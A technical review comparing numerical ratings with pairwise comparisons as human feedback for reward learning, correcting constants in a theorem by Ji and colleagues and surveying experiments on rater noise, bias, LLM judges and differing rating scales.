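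## The same bias in ratings and in comparisons

In Ji and colleagues' biased version of the BTL model, people no longer compare true rewards. They compare h(r), the same distorted value that their ratings report on average:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−g), where g = h(r(A)) − h(r(B))

With unlimited data the fitted rewards settle on h(r), up to a constant, just as average ratings do.

Ji and colleagues added this model when they revised their paper. In the abstract of the first version, from July 2023, they claimed that preference-based methods have lower suboptimality, but this claim rests on comparing biased ratings with unbiased comparisons. They dropped it from the October 2023 abstract, where they described how "human bias and uncertainty in feedback modelings" affect the guarantees of both methods and offered an explanation of why preferences work well "from a modeling perspective".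 In the new conclusion, they suggested that preference-based methods may succeed because people's comparisons contain milder bias and noise than their ratings. They did not change the title, which includes the phrase "provable benefits".

### Theorem 5 and its constants

This change comes from Theorem 5, which covers one prompt with two answers and compares how many ratings or comparisons a learner needs to pick the better answer with probability at least 1 − δ. According to the theorem, the number of ratings needed divided by the number of comparisons needed is below 0.25σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in a rating. The learner would then need fewer ratings than comparisons whenever σ is below 2.

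Both answers get the same number of ratings, so their LCB penalties are equal and cancel. The proof also assumes noise with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, which rules out the extreme ratings behind Theorem 1. This leaves only two averages to compare with a count of wins. The proof's constants are wrong on both sides.

Write L for ln(1/δ). With m ratings of each answer, the difference between the two averages has mean g and variance 2σ²/m. Hoeffding's inequality then bounds the probability that the averages come out in the wrong order by

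e^( −m g² / (4σ²) )

Setting this equal to δ gives m = 4σ²L/g² ratings for each answer, or 8σ²L/g² in total. Ji and colleagues give σ²L/g². They drop a factor of four when applying Hoeffding's inequality and a factor of two by counting the ratings of only one answer.

For comparisons they use a form of the Chernoff bound that suits rare events. It treats the variance of a single choice as p, the probability that A wins, when the variance is p(1 − p). Near p = 1/2 this makes the required number of comparisons twice as large as it should be. The sharper form of the bound is

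P(B wins at least half of n comparisons) ≤ ( 2√(p(1 − p)) )^n = ( 1 / cosh(g/2) )^n

so L / ln cosh(g/2) comparisons are enough. For small gaps this is close to 8L/g².

There is also a slip in the last step. As g shrinks, the ratio of the paper's own two formulas tends to σ²/16, and not to the 0.25σ² in the theorem. With both formulas corrected, the ratio is

8σ² ln cosh(g/2) / g²

which is at most σ² and approaches it as g shrinks. The threshold is therefore σ = 1. The table works through an example with g = 0.5, σ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05.

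| | Formulas in the paper | Corrected formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3 (of one answer) | 24 (of both answers) |
| Comparisons | 249 | 97 |
| Ratio | 0.012 | 0.25 |
| Limit of the ratio for small gaps | σ²/16 | σ² |

With only three ratings of each answer and normal noise, the learner picks the wrong answer 11% of the time, more than twice the permitted 5%. The corrected numbers are sufficient but somewhat larger than necessary, because they come from upper bounds on the failure probability. A direct calculation gives about 12 ratings or 45 comparisons, a ratio of 0.27, which is far above the 0.06 that Theorem 5 allows when σ = 0.5.

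So Theorem 5 is false as stated, but its qualitative conclusion still holds. Ratings need less data than comparisons if both have the same bias and the noise in ratings is small. The corrections matter most when σ is between 1 and 2, where ratings are better under the published threshold but comparisons are better under the corrected one, at least for small gaps.

### A shared bias changes the gap

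The bias enters both corrected formulas only through g, and neither formula contains the true rewards. For small gaps, the numbers of ratings and comparisons needed both grow as 1/g². If h shrinks such a gap to a third of its size, the learner needs about nine times as many judgements of either kind.

The next table applies the formulas to two pairs of answers, with σ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, before and after h squares the rewards.

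| True rewards | Gap without bias | Ratings | Comparisons | Gap after squaring | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.30 | 67 | 267 | 0.39 | 39 | 159 |
| 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.10 | 599 | 2,398 | 0.03 | 6,657 | 26,630 |

In all four cases the learner needs about four times as many comparisons as ratings. For gaps between 0 and 1, the ratio of ratings needed to comparisons needed stays between 0.96σ² and σ², so an order-preserving bias shared by both kinds of feedback has almost no effect on which one needs less data.

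It also removes the difference in rates between Ji and colleagues' bounds for ratings and for comparisons. When people compare h(r), the guarantee for pessimistic MLE applies to h(r), so the loss measured in biased reward still shrinks at n^(−1/2). To convert this into a loss of true reward when h is the square, one can use an inequality from Ji and colleagues' own analysis of ratings:

√a − √b ≤ √(a − b), for a ≥ b ≥ 0

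Here a and b are the biased rewards of the best answer and the chosen one. A loss of at most 0.01 in biased reward can therefore correspond to a loss of up to 0.1 in true reward, and the guarantee for comparisons weakens to n^(−1/4), the same rate as for ratings. The inequality is tight only when the chosen answer's reward is close to zero, where squaring is nearly flat. Around a reward of 0.5, squaring has a slope of about 1, so it barely changes small gaps.

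All this assumes that the bias doesn't change the noise. In Ji and colleagues' running example it does, because the noise in a rating is proportional to r² and shrinks together with the average. If the underlying normal error has a standard deviation of 1, ratings of the answers worth 0.2 and 0.1 have standard deviations of only 0.07 and 0.02. If that noise were normal, about 70 ratings would be enough to tell the answers apart. The noise in the comparisons doesn't change, so the learner still needs 26,630 of them. In this example, then, the shared bias favours ratings over comparisons.

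A learner that has numerical ratings can also try to remove bias by fitting the differences between ratings of answers to the same prompt. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) compare this method with fitting the ratings directly. Their model allows the ratings for each prompt to have their own constant shift, which can mislead a reward model that shares information between prompts. When the learner chooses from a finite set of reward functions, their bound for fitting ratings directly contains a term for this shift that more data cannot shrink. Their bound for fitting differences has no such term.

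Taking differences doesn't undo h, because the average difference between two ratings is g, which h has already distorted. Taking differences can also lose information. Suppose the reward is an unknown weight times a single feature, and two answers have feature values of 1.0 and 1.1. If there is no such shift, the two ratings contain about 440 times as much information about the weight as their difference does. Lee and colleagues find the same trade-off in general for rewards that are weighted sums of features, and neither method is always better. A learner that has only comparisons can't use the direct fit.

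### The noise built into the BTL model

The threshold σ = 1 may look like a fact about how careful raters must be, but it depends on a convention. The BTL formula contains noise of its own, since people sometimes choose the answer that seems worse to them, and Ji and colleagues fix the amount of that noise when they leave out the temperature. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, write the model with an explicit noise parameter. Calling it τ, the formula becomes

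P(A preferred to B) = 1 / ( 1 + e^(−g/τ) )

The learner then needs L / ln cosh(g/(2τ)) comparisons, and the ratio of ratings to comparisons is at most σ²/τ². Only the relative size of σ and τ matters, and Theorem 5 sets τ to 1.

When τ = 1 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, comparisons are very noisy, because raters pick the worse answer 27% of the time even at the largest possible gap. Ratings on the same scale can't be nearly as noisy, because their standard deviation is at most 0.5. Under the corrected theorem, ratings therefore have an advantage of at least a factor of four, however careless the raters are.

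The next table keeps g = 0.5, σ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05 and changes only τ.

| τ | Chance that the better answer wins a comparison | Comparisons needed | Ratings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 97 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 25 | 24 |
| 0.25 | 88% | 7 | 24 |
| 0.1 | 99% | 2 | 24 |

The last row also shows what happens if a developer switches to a scale of 0 to 10 and forgets to adjust the BTL formula. The number of comparisons falls from 97 to 2, even though people are no better at judging.

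In practice, a developer who wants to measure τ needs to know the gap g in the units of the ratings, because choices alone reveal only g/τ. One way is to collect ratings and comparisons on the same pairs of answers. If the average ratings of two answers differ by 0.5 and people prefer the higher-rated one 73% of the time, then g/τ = ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1, and τ is about 0.5. This works only if ratings and comparisons share the same h.

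Even then, a single τ may not describe every pair. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) points out that people may split evenly between two answers either because they are about equally good or because the difference is hard to notice. It shows that comparisons alone generally can't tell these two explanations apart, and that uneven attention can make an ordinary BTL fit rank answers wrongly.

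Differences in τ between pairs can mislead the learner even when there is no bias. Suppose answers A, B and C are worth 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, and people compare A and B only with C. It is hard to tell that A is better than C (τ = 1) but easy to tell that B is (τ = 0.1). The BTL fit puts A 0.3 above C and B 2.0 above C, so the learner picks B. It gets the order of A and B wrong even though people prefer the better answer more often than not in both pairs.

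*Attention Limited Reward Learning* finds a cyclic pattern in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. The pattern is too large to be sampling noise, and no single reward per model can produce it, whatever the value of τ. A separate case study on perceptual comparisons finds that response times and gaze add information about the size of the gap beyond what the choices provide, so these measurements might help to distinguish a small gap from a difficult judgement.

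### Equal noise in both tasks

A fairer test gives the two kinds of feedback the same noise as well as the same bias. Thurstone's model, an older alternative to BTL, makes this easy. Each answer leaves an impression equal to h(r) plus normal noise with standard deviation σ. A person who rates the answer reports the impression as a number, and a person who compares two answers picks the one with the larger impression. The difference between two impressions has standard deviation σ√2, so

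P(A preferred to B) = Φ( g / (σ√2) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

The comparison discards the size of the difference and keeps only its sign. Statisticians measure the cost of this with Fisher information, which tells how precisely one observation pins down an unknown quantity, here g. Two ratings, one of each answer, give an estimate of g with variance 2σ², so their information is 1/(2σ²). For a yes-or-no outcome, the information is the squared slope of p as a function of g, divided by p(1 − p). At small gaps the slope is 1/(2σ√π) and p(1 − p) is 1/4, which gives

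1/(4πσ²) ÷ 1/4 = 1/(πσ²)

Dividing this by 1/(2σ²) gives 2/π, so a comparison keeps about 64% of the information in a pair of ratings.

Whether ratings or comparisons are more efficient depends on whether the developer counts pairs or labels. For small gaps, the learner needs 4σ²L/g² pairs of ratings or 2πσ²L/g² comparisons, so ratings need about 36% fewer pairs. But each pair of ratings takes two labels and each comparison takes one, so comparisons need about 21% fewer labels. If reading the answers takes most of the time, the number of pairs is a better measure of the work. The number of labels matters more if people skim the answers and spend their effort on choosing a number, or if the developer pays per label.

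In the example with g = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, the better answer wins 76% of comparisons under Thurstone's model, and the learner needs 19 comparisons or 24 ratings. The BTL version with τ = 1 required 97 comparisons for the same task, because for small gaps it is equivalent to Thurstone's model with σ = 1.13. In the example for Theorem 5, people are therefore more than twice as noisy when they compare answers as when they rate them. Without that difference, learning from ratings no longer takes fewer labels than learning from comparisons.

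The advantage of comparisons per label is fragile too, because it holds only for two answers. Suppose K answers to a prompt have similar rewards, and n labels are spread evenly over the answers or over all possible pairs. The variance of an estimated gap is then

with ratings: 2Kσ²/n

with comparisons: π(K − 1)σ²/n

To match the precision of 100 ratings, the learner needs 79 comparisons with two answers per prompt, 105 with three, 118 with four and 141 with ten. As the number of answers (K) grows, the comparisons needed approach 157. A developer who collects several answers to each prompt would do slightly better with ratings, even when paying per label, if the noise really is equal.

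Shah and colleagues prove a more general result about the two noise levels. They consider d items and ask how accurately the best possible method can estimate all their qualities in the worst case. With noise σ_c in ratings, the squared error per item is dσ_c²/n. With Thurstone comparisons whose difference has noise σ_o, it lies between

0.0008 κ dσ_o²/n and (5/κ²) dσ_o²/n

where κ = Φ(2B/σ_o)(1 − Φ(2B/σ_o)) and B limits the size of the qualities. Both errors depend on n and d in the same way, so collecting more data doesn't change which method is better. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) draws the same conclusion: the choice depends only on the two noise levels and the range of the qualities. The factor that grows with K above fits within this result, since it never exceeds two and the unspecified part of the bounds is much wider than that.

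The theorem seldom settles a practical choice because the gap between its two thresholds is so wide. With B = 1 and σ_o = 1, σ_c must be above about 100 for the theorem to guarantee that comparisons are better, and below about 0.004 for it to guarantee that ratings are better. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are loose when noise is small relative to the differences between items. They recommend estimating both noise levels from a few questions with known answers before choosing a method.

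They also address the argument that a comparison can't contain more information than two ratings, since anyone who has both ratings can work out which is higher. The 2/π calculation confirms this for people who compare answers by forming two impressions that are just as noisy as their ratings. The argument fails if people judge differences more directly and with less noise, as Shah and colleagues' experiments suggest they do for many tasks. For comparisons to need fewer pairs than ratings when gaps are small, the noise in the impressions people compare only has to be below √(2/π), or about 80%, of the noise in their ratings.

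## What experiments show about noise and bias in each kind of feedback

To test whether people are less noisy when they compare, Shah and colleagues measured workers' errors in each format on Amazon Mechanical Turk, which pays people for small online jobs. The seven tasks included estimating how much of a box a circle fills, counting spelling mistakes and judging the pitch of a piano note. Each task had 100 workers, randomly assigned to one of two versions. Workers in the rating version entered a number for each item, while those in the comparison version saw the same items in pairs and picked the one with the larger number.

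To score both versions the same way, the researchers turned the ratings into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher, and counted a tie as half an error. In the five tasks with correct answers, an error was a pair in the wrong order. The other two tasks, on advertising taglines and search results, had no correct answers, so the researchers counted how often workers disagreed with each other. The table gives the revised figures from *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, a later paper by the same group.

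| Task | Error, comparisons | Error, ratings | Median time, comparisons | Median time, ratings | Noise in comparisons as a share of noise in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s | 32–61% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s | 56–66% |
| Age from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s | 73–85% |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s | 79–80% |
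| Distance between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s | 81–88% |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s | no correct answers |
| Quality of taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s | no correct answers |

The last column comes from applying Thurstone's model to both error rates and is not in the paper. The higher figure holds if all pairs in a task had the same gap, and the lower one if the gaps followed a bell curve. Comparisons need fewer pairs than ratings below a threshold of about 80%. Circles and piano notes are well below it, distances are slightly above it, and ages and spelling mistakes are too close to it to tell. In five of the seven tasks, the error rates differ by four points or less, which could be due to chance with about 50 workers in each group.

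Workers finished the comparison version in 44% to 73% of the time the rating version took, but a single comparison may not have been faster than a single rating. If each item appeared in only one pair, the comparison group gave half as many answers and took about as long or longer on each.

The original 2014 figures favoured comparisons more strongly than the revised ones do. Ratings of distances originally put 46% of pairs in the wrong order, but the revised figure is 20%. For taglines, the original figures showed workers disagreeing 29% of the time when comparing and 31% when rating. The revised figures are 44% and 42%, which makes taglines the only task where ratings had the lower error.

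Shah and colleagues also tested each kind of feedback with several people's judgements combined. For three tasks, they drew five workers from each group, estimated the value of every item from their answers, and repeated this 100 times. For distances, the squared error per item was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with ratings. For piano notes, it was 0.444 with comparisons and 0.508 with ratings. Ratings had the lower error for spelling mistakes, 0.350 against 0.358, but this difference is much smaller than the variation between runs. Comparisons ordered the items more accurately on all three tasks, and order matters more than squared error for a learner that only has to pick the best answer.

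The result for combined ratings of distances looks suspect. These ratings had a rank correlation of 0.085 with the truth, so they put about 46% of pairs in the wrong order. Five people together should do better than one, yet individual workers got only 20% of pairs wrong according to the revised table. A few absurd guesses could have distorted the averages. But the combined results may also not have been revised, because 46% is the error rate reported for individual workers before the revision, and *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* repeats the 2014 results for combined judgements unchanged.

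In the group's theory, which method is better depends only on the two noise levels and the range of the true values. According to the paper, however, the theory's constants are too loose to predict the results for the three tasks.

### What an error rate can't detect

Both papers treat human error as noise. They mention that raters can have personal biases or inflate their scores, but their models have no term for either.

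Their error rate also can't reveal the order-preserving bias in Ji and colleagues' model. If every worker halved their estimate of each distance, every pair would keep its order and the error rate wouldn't change. A bias that reversed the order of some items would raise the error rate, but the error rate alone couldn't distinguish it from noise. Averaging the answers to each item could separate the two, at least for questions with known answers. About 50 people rated the same items in most tasks, so averaging would remove most of the noise and leave the bias.

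The accuracy of people's choices isn't quite the right evidence that comparisons are unbiased either, though Ji and colleagues base that assumption on it. Someone who compares the squares of two rewards still tends to prefer the better answer, and for the answers worth 0.8 and 0.5 they do so slightly more often than someone who compares the rewards themselves.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same chatbot answers

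In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had annotators rate individual answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot, on a scale of 1 to 7. Annotators separately compared pairs of the same answers and could call them equal. The ranking implied by the ratings matched the comparison for only 40.6% of 500 pairs.

In most mismatches, one method gave a tie and the other a winner (45% of all pairs). In another 14% of pairs, the methods picked opposite winners. Ties were more common with ratings (41% of pairs) than with comparisons (31%), as expected from a rating scale with only seven steps.

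Ratings and comparisons picked opposite winners in 34% of the pairs for which both picked a winner. Noise alone could produce this much disagreement, because two methods that each independently choose the worse answer 22% of the time would conflict just as often. Bansal and colleagues also measured how often one person's comparison matched the majority verdict of three others, giving half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Ratings and comparisons matched 63.1% of the time under the same scoring rule, so changing the method altered the verdict about as much as changing the person.

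There is weaker evidence that ratings and comparisons lead people to value different qualities. According to the paper's abstract, people rate dense answers higher but favour accuracy when they compare. But in an example in the main text, the people who compared two answers preferred the denser one, while the people who rated them marked it down for its density. A few examples can't establish a systematic bias in either direction.

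*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) used a more closely matched design. Three to five annotators looked at each prompt with two answers. They first rated both answers for helpfulness on a five-point scale, then said which was better and by how much, without the option of a tie. The difference in helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the strength of the preference.

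Even so, comparisons picked up differences that the ratings missed. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. The data don't show whether these preferences reflect real differences too small for a five-point scale or a shared liking for something unrelated to helpfulness.

The dataset shows a possible bias towards the second answer in both kinds of feedback. Annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, and gave the second a higher helpfulness rating in 39.3% of pairs and the first in 33.9%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second answers, or that people favour whatever they read last. If reading order is the cause, the bias is about equally large in ratings and comparisons.

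The researchers then trained reward models on both kinds of feedback, starting from the same language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer.

| Training data and method | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Comparisons, ordinary BTL fit | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, with stronger preferences weighted more | 92.7% |
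| Ratings first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7% |

On matched data, comparisons had no advantage over ratings. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information in it, including the strength of preferences. Using both formats gave the best result, which they attribute to complementary information in the two datasets.

The design helped the comparisons in some ways. The researchers removed the 10% of tasks on which annotators disagreed most, as well as the 22% with no clear overall preference, and the benchmark itself consists of comparisons. The design also helped the ratings, because annotators saw both answers while rating, which made their ratings partly comparisons. People who rate one answer at a time, as in Bansal and colleagues' study, might do worse.

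In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated the movements of two simulated robots whose true reward was known. They often gave different ratings to movements that had earned nearly the same reward. Policies trained on their ratings still came close to those trained on consistent simulated ratings, so noisy ratings were good enough for these tasks. The experiment has no matching results for human comparisons.

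### When a language model is the judge

Developers often replace human annotators with language models, which can also give ratings or comparisons. The models' errors may not resemble people's, so results from model annotators are only indirect evidence about human bias.

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested how easily irrelevant features sway language-model judges, using four open Llama and Qwen models released in 2024. Each judge first chose between two answers. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering, with instructions to leave the facts and any mistakes unchanged. The rewrite reversed the verdict in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the answers directly, but in only about 9% when it scored each answer from 1 to 7. The result was similar for all three features and for small and large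 judges.

These answers had no objectively correct ranking, and some rewrites may have improved them. The researchers therefore ran a second test with three formatting instructions that a program could check, and told the judges to consider only those. When both answers followed all three instructions and one also had an irrelevant feature, the judges gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of pairs. When comparing the answers directly, they declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of pairs, although ties were allowed.

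The rating scale may account for some of this difference. Answers that follow every instruction deserve a 7, the top score, so an assertive tone can't raise their ratings. Lower on the scale, rounding can hide a small bias, just as it hides small differences in quality. For example, if an assertive tone raises a judge's impression of an answer by 0.2 points and the judge rounds to whole numbers, the score changes only about one time in five. But if the same judge compares that answer with an otherwise equal one, it can pick the assertive answer every time.

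The ratings did remain accurate when the answers really differed in quality. Tripathi and colleagues paired an answer that followed all the instructions with one that broke one, two or three of them. Ratings and comparisons both usually identified the better answer. When the worse answer also sounded assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if it had broken only one or two instructions, while ratings were about as accurate as before. The bias toward assertiveness reversed the order of the answers more often in comparisons than in ratings.

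Making the answers of three low-ranked models more assertive raised the models considerably in a ranking based on comparisons and less in one based on scores. This effect could matter for public leaderboards that rank chatbots by comparing their answers.

Other experiments with model judges favour comparisons. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) tests models that assess how well robots carry out tasks. On 1,000 test cases, its own model's comparisons had a rank correlation of 0.55 with human judgements, and its ratings had one of 0.42. The figures for an earlier model were 0.49 and 0.38, and comparisons had the higher correlation for every model tested.

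The two findings are compatible. A judge that compares answers may notice more of the differences between them, including ones that shouldn't count. This sensitivity improves its results on ordinary test cases, but Tripathi and colleagues chose cases where it makes them worse. Measuring the judge's agreement with people also can't reveal a bias that both share.

### Does less bias explain the success of comparisons?

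Ji and colleagues infer from the success of chatbots trained on comparisons that comparisons have milder bias and noise than ratings. This inference requires evidence that comparisons outperform ratings under otherwise equal conditions. The chatbots' success isn't such evidence, because it doesn't show how well they would have done if trained on ratings. In Wang and colleagues' matched experiment, the two kinds of feedback worked about equally well.

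The Mechanical Turk experiments support the part of the inference about noise, but the support is clear only for circles and piano notes. The part about bias has much less support. None of these experiments shows that a systematic bias is smaller in people's comparisons than in their ratings. In the only one that deliberately tried to induce a bias, the judges were models, and their comparisons were more vulnerable than their ratings.

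Comparisons could also succeed for reasons unrelated to human bias, such as the fact that researchers usually evaluate chatbots with comparisons. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings from GPT-3.5 and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from Alpaca-7B. People then judged the chosen answers against those of an older OpenAI model. When people compared the answers directly, the comparison-trained reward model raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained one raised it by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5 points. Training on comparisons therefore showed no advantage when people rated the answers, although the last two figures are too close to say that training on ratings was better.

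The rest of the training process can matter far more than the format of the feedback. Wang and colleagues trained the same chatbot with several algorithms and tested it on Arena Hard, a benchmark that uses a language model as judge. Training directly on the comparisons gave a score of about 53, slightly below the chatbot's score of 56 before training. With their best reward model, one reinforcement-learning algorithm reached 59 and another reached 85. The gain to 85 depended mainly on the algorithm, though someone who saw only that result might credit the comparisons.

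Comparisons also have practical advantages, even if they are exactly as biased as ratings. Annotators don't have to agree on what a rating of 7 means, and they can express a preference between two answers they would rate the same.

A direct test of Ji and colleagues' assumption would need items with known true values, such as the circles on Mechanical Turk. Suppose people rate what fraction of a box a circle fills, and their average rating is the square of the true fraction. One pair of circles fills 0.1 and 0.2 of the box, and another pair fills 0.6 and 0.7. The true gap is 0.1 in both pairs, but the gap in average ratings is 0.03 in the first and 0.13 in the second.

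If comparisons are free of the bias, people should pick the larger circle equally often in both pairs, which would be 73% of the time with the BTL model's noise parameter τ at 0.1. If comparisons share the bias of the ratings, the figures would be 57% and 79%. Two hundred comparisons of each pair would be enough to tell these cases apart if people find both differences equally easy to see. Otherwise, the experimenter would need more pairs with different gaps to separate the effect of bias from that of difficulty.

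## Raters who use the scale differently

Ji and colleagues analyse a single rater with one bias function, and leave groups of raters to future work. Training data for chatbots usually come from many people, some more lenient than others. Averaging their ratings can then put answers in the wrong order, even if every rater has rated every answer.

### How pooling reverses the order

Suppose answers A and B are worth 0.8 and 0.5. A lenient rater adds 0.1 to every rating and a severe one subtracts 0.3. Each answer gets 100 ratings, but the lenient rater happens to see mostly B.

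| | Ratings of A | Average for A | Ratings of B | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient rater | 10 | 0.90 | 90 | 0.60 |
| Severe rater | 90 | 0.50 | 10 | 0.20 |
| Pooled | 100 | 0.54 | 100 | 0.56 |

Both raters put A 0.3 above B, yet the pooled averages put B ahead. The size of the error follows from

pooled gap = true gap − (difference in offsets) × (difference in the lenient rater's share)

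which here is 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.8, or −0.02. More ratings don't help if the raters keep dividing the work in this way. LCB doesn't help either, because both answers have the same number of ratings and therefore the same penalty. With enough data it picks B and loses 0.3.

If raters are assigned to answers at random, their offsets act as extra noise, which shrinks only as more people rate each answer. Suppose offsets follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a separate group of three people rates each answer. The offsets alone then reverse the order of A and B about 3% of the time, even if each person rates the answer often enough to average out all other noise.

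### What cancels when one person judges both answers

A constant shift cancels in the BTL formula, so both raters pick A 57.4% of the time, and it doesn't matter how the comparisons are divided between them. The shift also cancels in ratings if each person rates both answers and the learner uses only the difference between the two ratings.

Only offsets cancel, though. Some raters also stretch the scale, perceiving a gap of 0.3 as 3. Suppose half of the raters do this and the rest perceive gaps correctly. Suppose also that there is a third answer, C, worth 0.2. A then beats B in 76% of comparisons, and B beats C equally often. Given these rates, the BTL model predicts that A beats C 91% of the time, but the true rate is 82%, so no single set of rewards can reproduce all three rates.

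*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) simulates judges who differ in sensitivity. As data accumulate, the ordinary Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model's confidence intervals shrink but some of its error remains, so the intervals contain the true scores less and less often. When the model gives each judge a separate sensitivity, its 95% intervals contain the true scores about 95% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the same remedy for chatbot training.

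Giving each rater a separate sensitivity isn't enough to represent raters who want different things. In an example from *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (2026), a coding expert prefers answer A to B while the panel as a whole prefers B. The paper's model estimates both preferences, whereas a pooled fit would show only the panel's. A developer still has to decide which preference to train on.

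### Ratings on arbitrary scales

Raters may distort the scale in stranger ways than shifting or stretching it. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, prove that such ratings still contain usable information beyond the order in which each rater puts the items, though many researchers have concluded that only the order is usable.

In this model, rater j gives an item of true value x the score f_j(x). The learner knows only that each f_j is strictly increasing. An adversary may choose all these functions and the true values, and then items are assigned to raters at random. To beat a method that uses only rankings, a method that uses scores must have a lower expected error for every choice the adversary could make.

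The basic case has two items and two raters, who score one item each. Neither rater compares the items, so a method that uses only rankings has to guess and is right half the time. Picking the item with the higher score can do no better. If one rater's lowest score is above the other's highest, this rule always picks the item the lenient rater scored, which is the worse one half the time. Wang and Shah show that every deterministic rule fails for some choice by the adversary.

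Their own rule therefore includes a random element. It picks the item with the higher score with probability

(1 + w(t)) / 2

where t is the difference between the scores and w is any strictly increasing function with values from 0 up to, but not including, 1. One example is w(t) = t/(1 + t).

The proof is short. Let d be the better item's score minus the worse item's, and let G(d) be the probability that the rule picks the better item. G increases with d, and G(−d) = 1 − G(d). If x₁ is the larger true value, the two equally likely assignments give

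d₁ = f₁(x₁) − f₂(x₂) and d₂ = f₂(x₁) − f₁(x₂)

Adding them and regrouping by rater gives

d₁ + d₂ = [f₁(x₁) − f₁(x₂)] + [f₂(x₁) − f₂(x₂)] > 0

because each rater gives the better item a higher score than they would give the worse one. So d₁ is greater than −d₂, and G(d₁) is greater than G(−d₂), which equals 1 − G(d₂). The average of G(d₁) and G(d₂) is therefore above one half.

Suppose the true values are 2 and 1, and one rater reports them exactly while the other, lenient rater adds 5. If the lenient rater rates the better item, the scores are 7 and 1, and the rule with w(t) = t/(1 + t) is right 93% of the time. If the lenient rater rates the worse item, the scores are 2 and 6, and the rule is right 10% of the time. On average it is right 51.4% of the time, slightly better than chance, because the scores are further apart when the lenient rater rates the better item.

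The next table changes only the amount that the lenient rater adds.

| Lenient rater adds | Randomised rule is right | Higher score is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 100% |
| 2 | 56% | 50% |
| 5 | 51.4% | 50% |
| 50 | 50.02% | 50% |

For large offsets, the gain over guessing shrinks roughly with the square of the offset. The theorem guarantees no minimum gain, so an adversary can make it as small as they like. The rule also makes more errors when raters agree on the scale, since it is wrong a quarter of the time on a pair that choosing the higher score always gets right. In a simulation by Wang and Shah with true values between 0 and 1, the rule made about a quarter fewer errors than guessing when both raters were exact, and 9% fewer when one of them added 1 to their scores.

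### How far the result reaches

The same idea works for longer lists. Wang and Shah have each rater score a random pair of items. Their method starts from a ranking that agrees with every rater's order, then uses the scores to decide between neighbouring items whose order the raters' rankings leave open. If all true rankings are equally likely, it recovers the complete ranking more often than any method that uses rankings alone. In their simulations, the advantage shrank as the list grew, because the method only swaps neighbours.

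This is a reason to keep the numbers that raters have already given, but not to collect ratings instead of comparisons. Without noise, one person who compares both items always finds the better one, while two people who score one item each do barely better than guessing in the example. Wang and Shah also limit their claim to careful work such as peer review. They note that in quick online tasks, people's scores may contradict their own rankings, and rankings are often faster to give.

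Even for ratings on different scales, the randomised rule is rarely the best choice. With many raters, Wang and Shah apply it to each pair of scores and take a majority vote of the results. They prove that this always beats guessing and that picking the item with the higher average doesn't always do so. In their counterexample, one rater's offset outweighs all the other ratings combined, however many there are. With moderate offsets, averaging does much better than the majority vote. If each pair of raters has one who scores exactly and one who adds 5, and chance decides who rates which item, the majority vote needs about 3,300 pairs to be right 95% of the time, while the average needs about 70.

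The largest omission is noise. The main theorems assume that a rater's score depends only on the item's true value. An appendix adds noise, but only for two items and two raters, and only if the noise has the same distribution in every rating. If the noise differs between items, the rule can do badly. Suppose the lenient rater in the example always gives the worse item a 6, but gives the better one a 1 or a 13 with equal probability. The better item's average is still 7, but the rule now finds it only 42% of the time. The condition also fails in Ji and colleagues' running example, where the noise depends on the true reward. With longer lists, noisy raters can contradict each other, so the method may have no ranking to start from that agrees with all of them.

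Random assignment is just as important. If the lenient rater gets the worse item 90% of the time, as in this section's first table, the rule is right only 18% of the time.

### Estimating each rater's scale

A learner can estimate and remove simple differences between raters. The most common model of these differences is the additive one that Li and colleagues use for video ratings. The Swiss National Science Foundation uses it for grant reviews, according to *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025).

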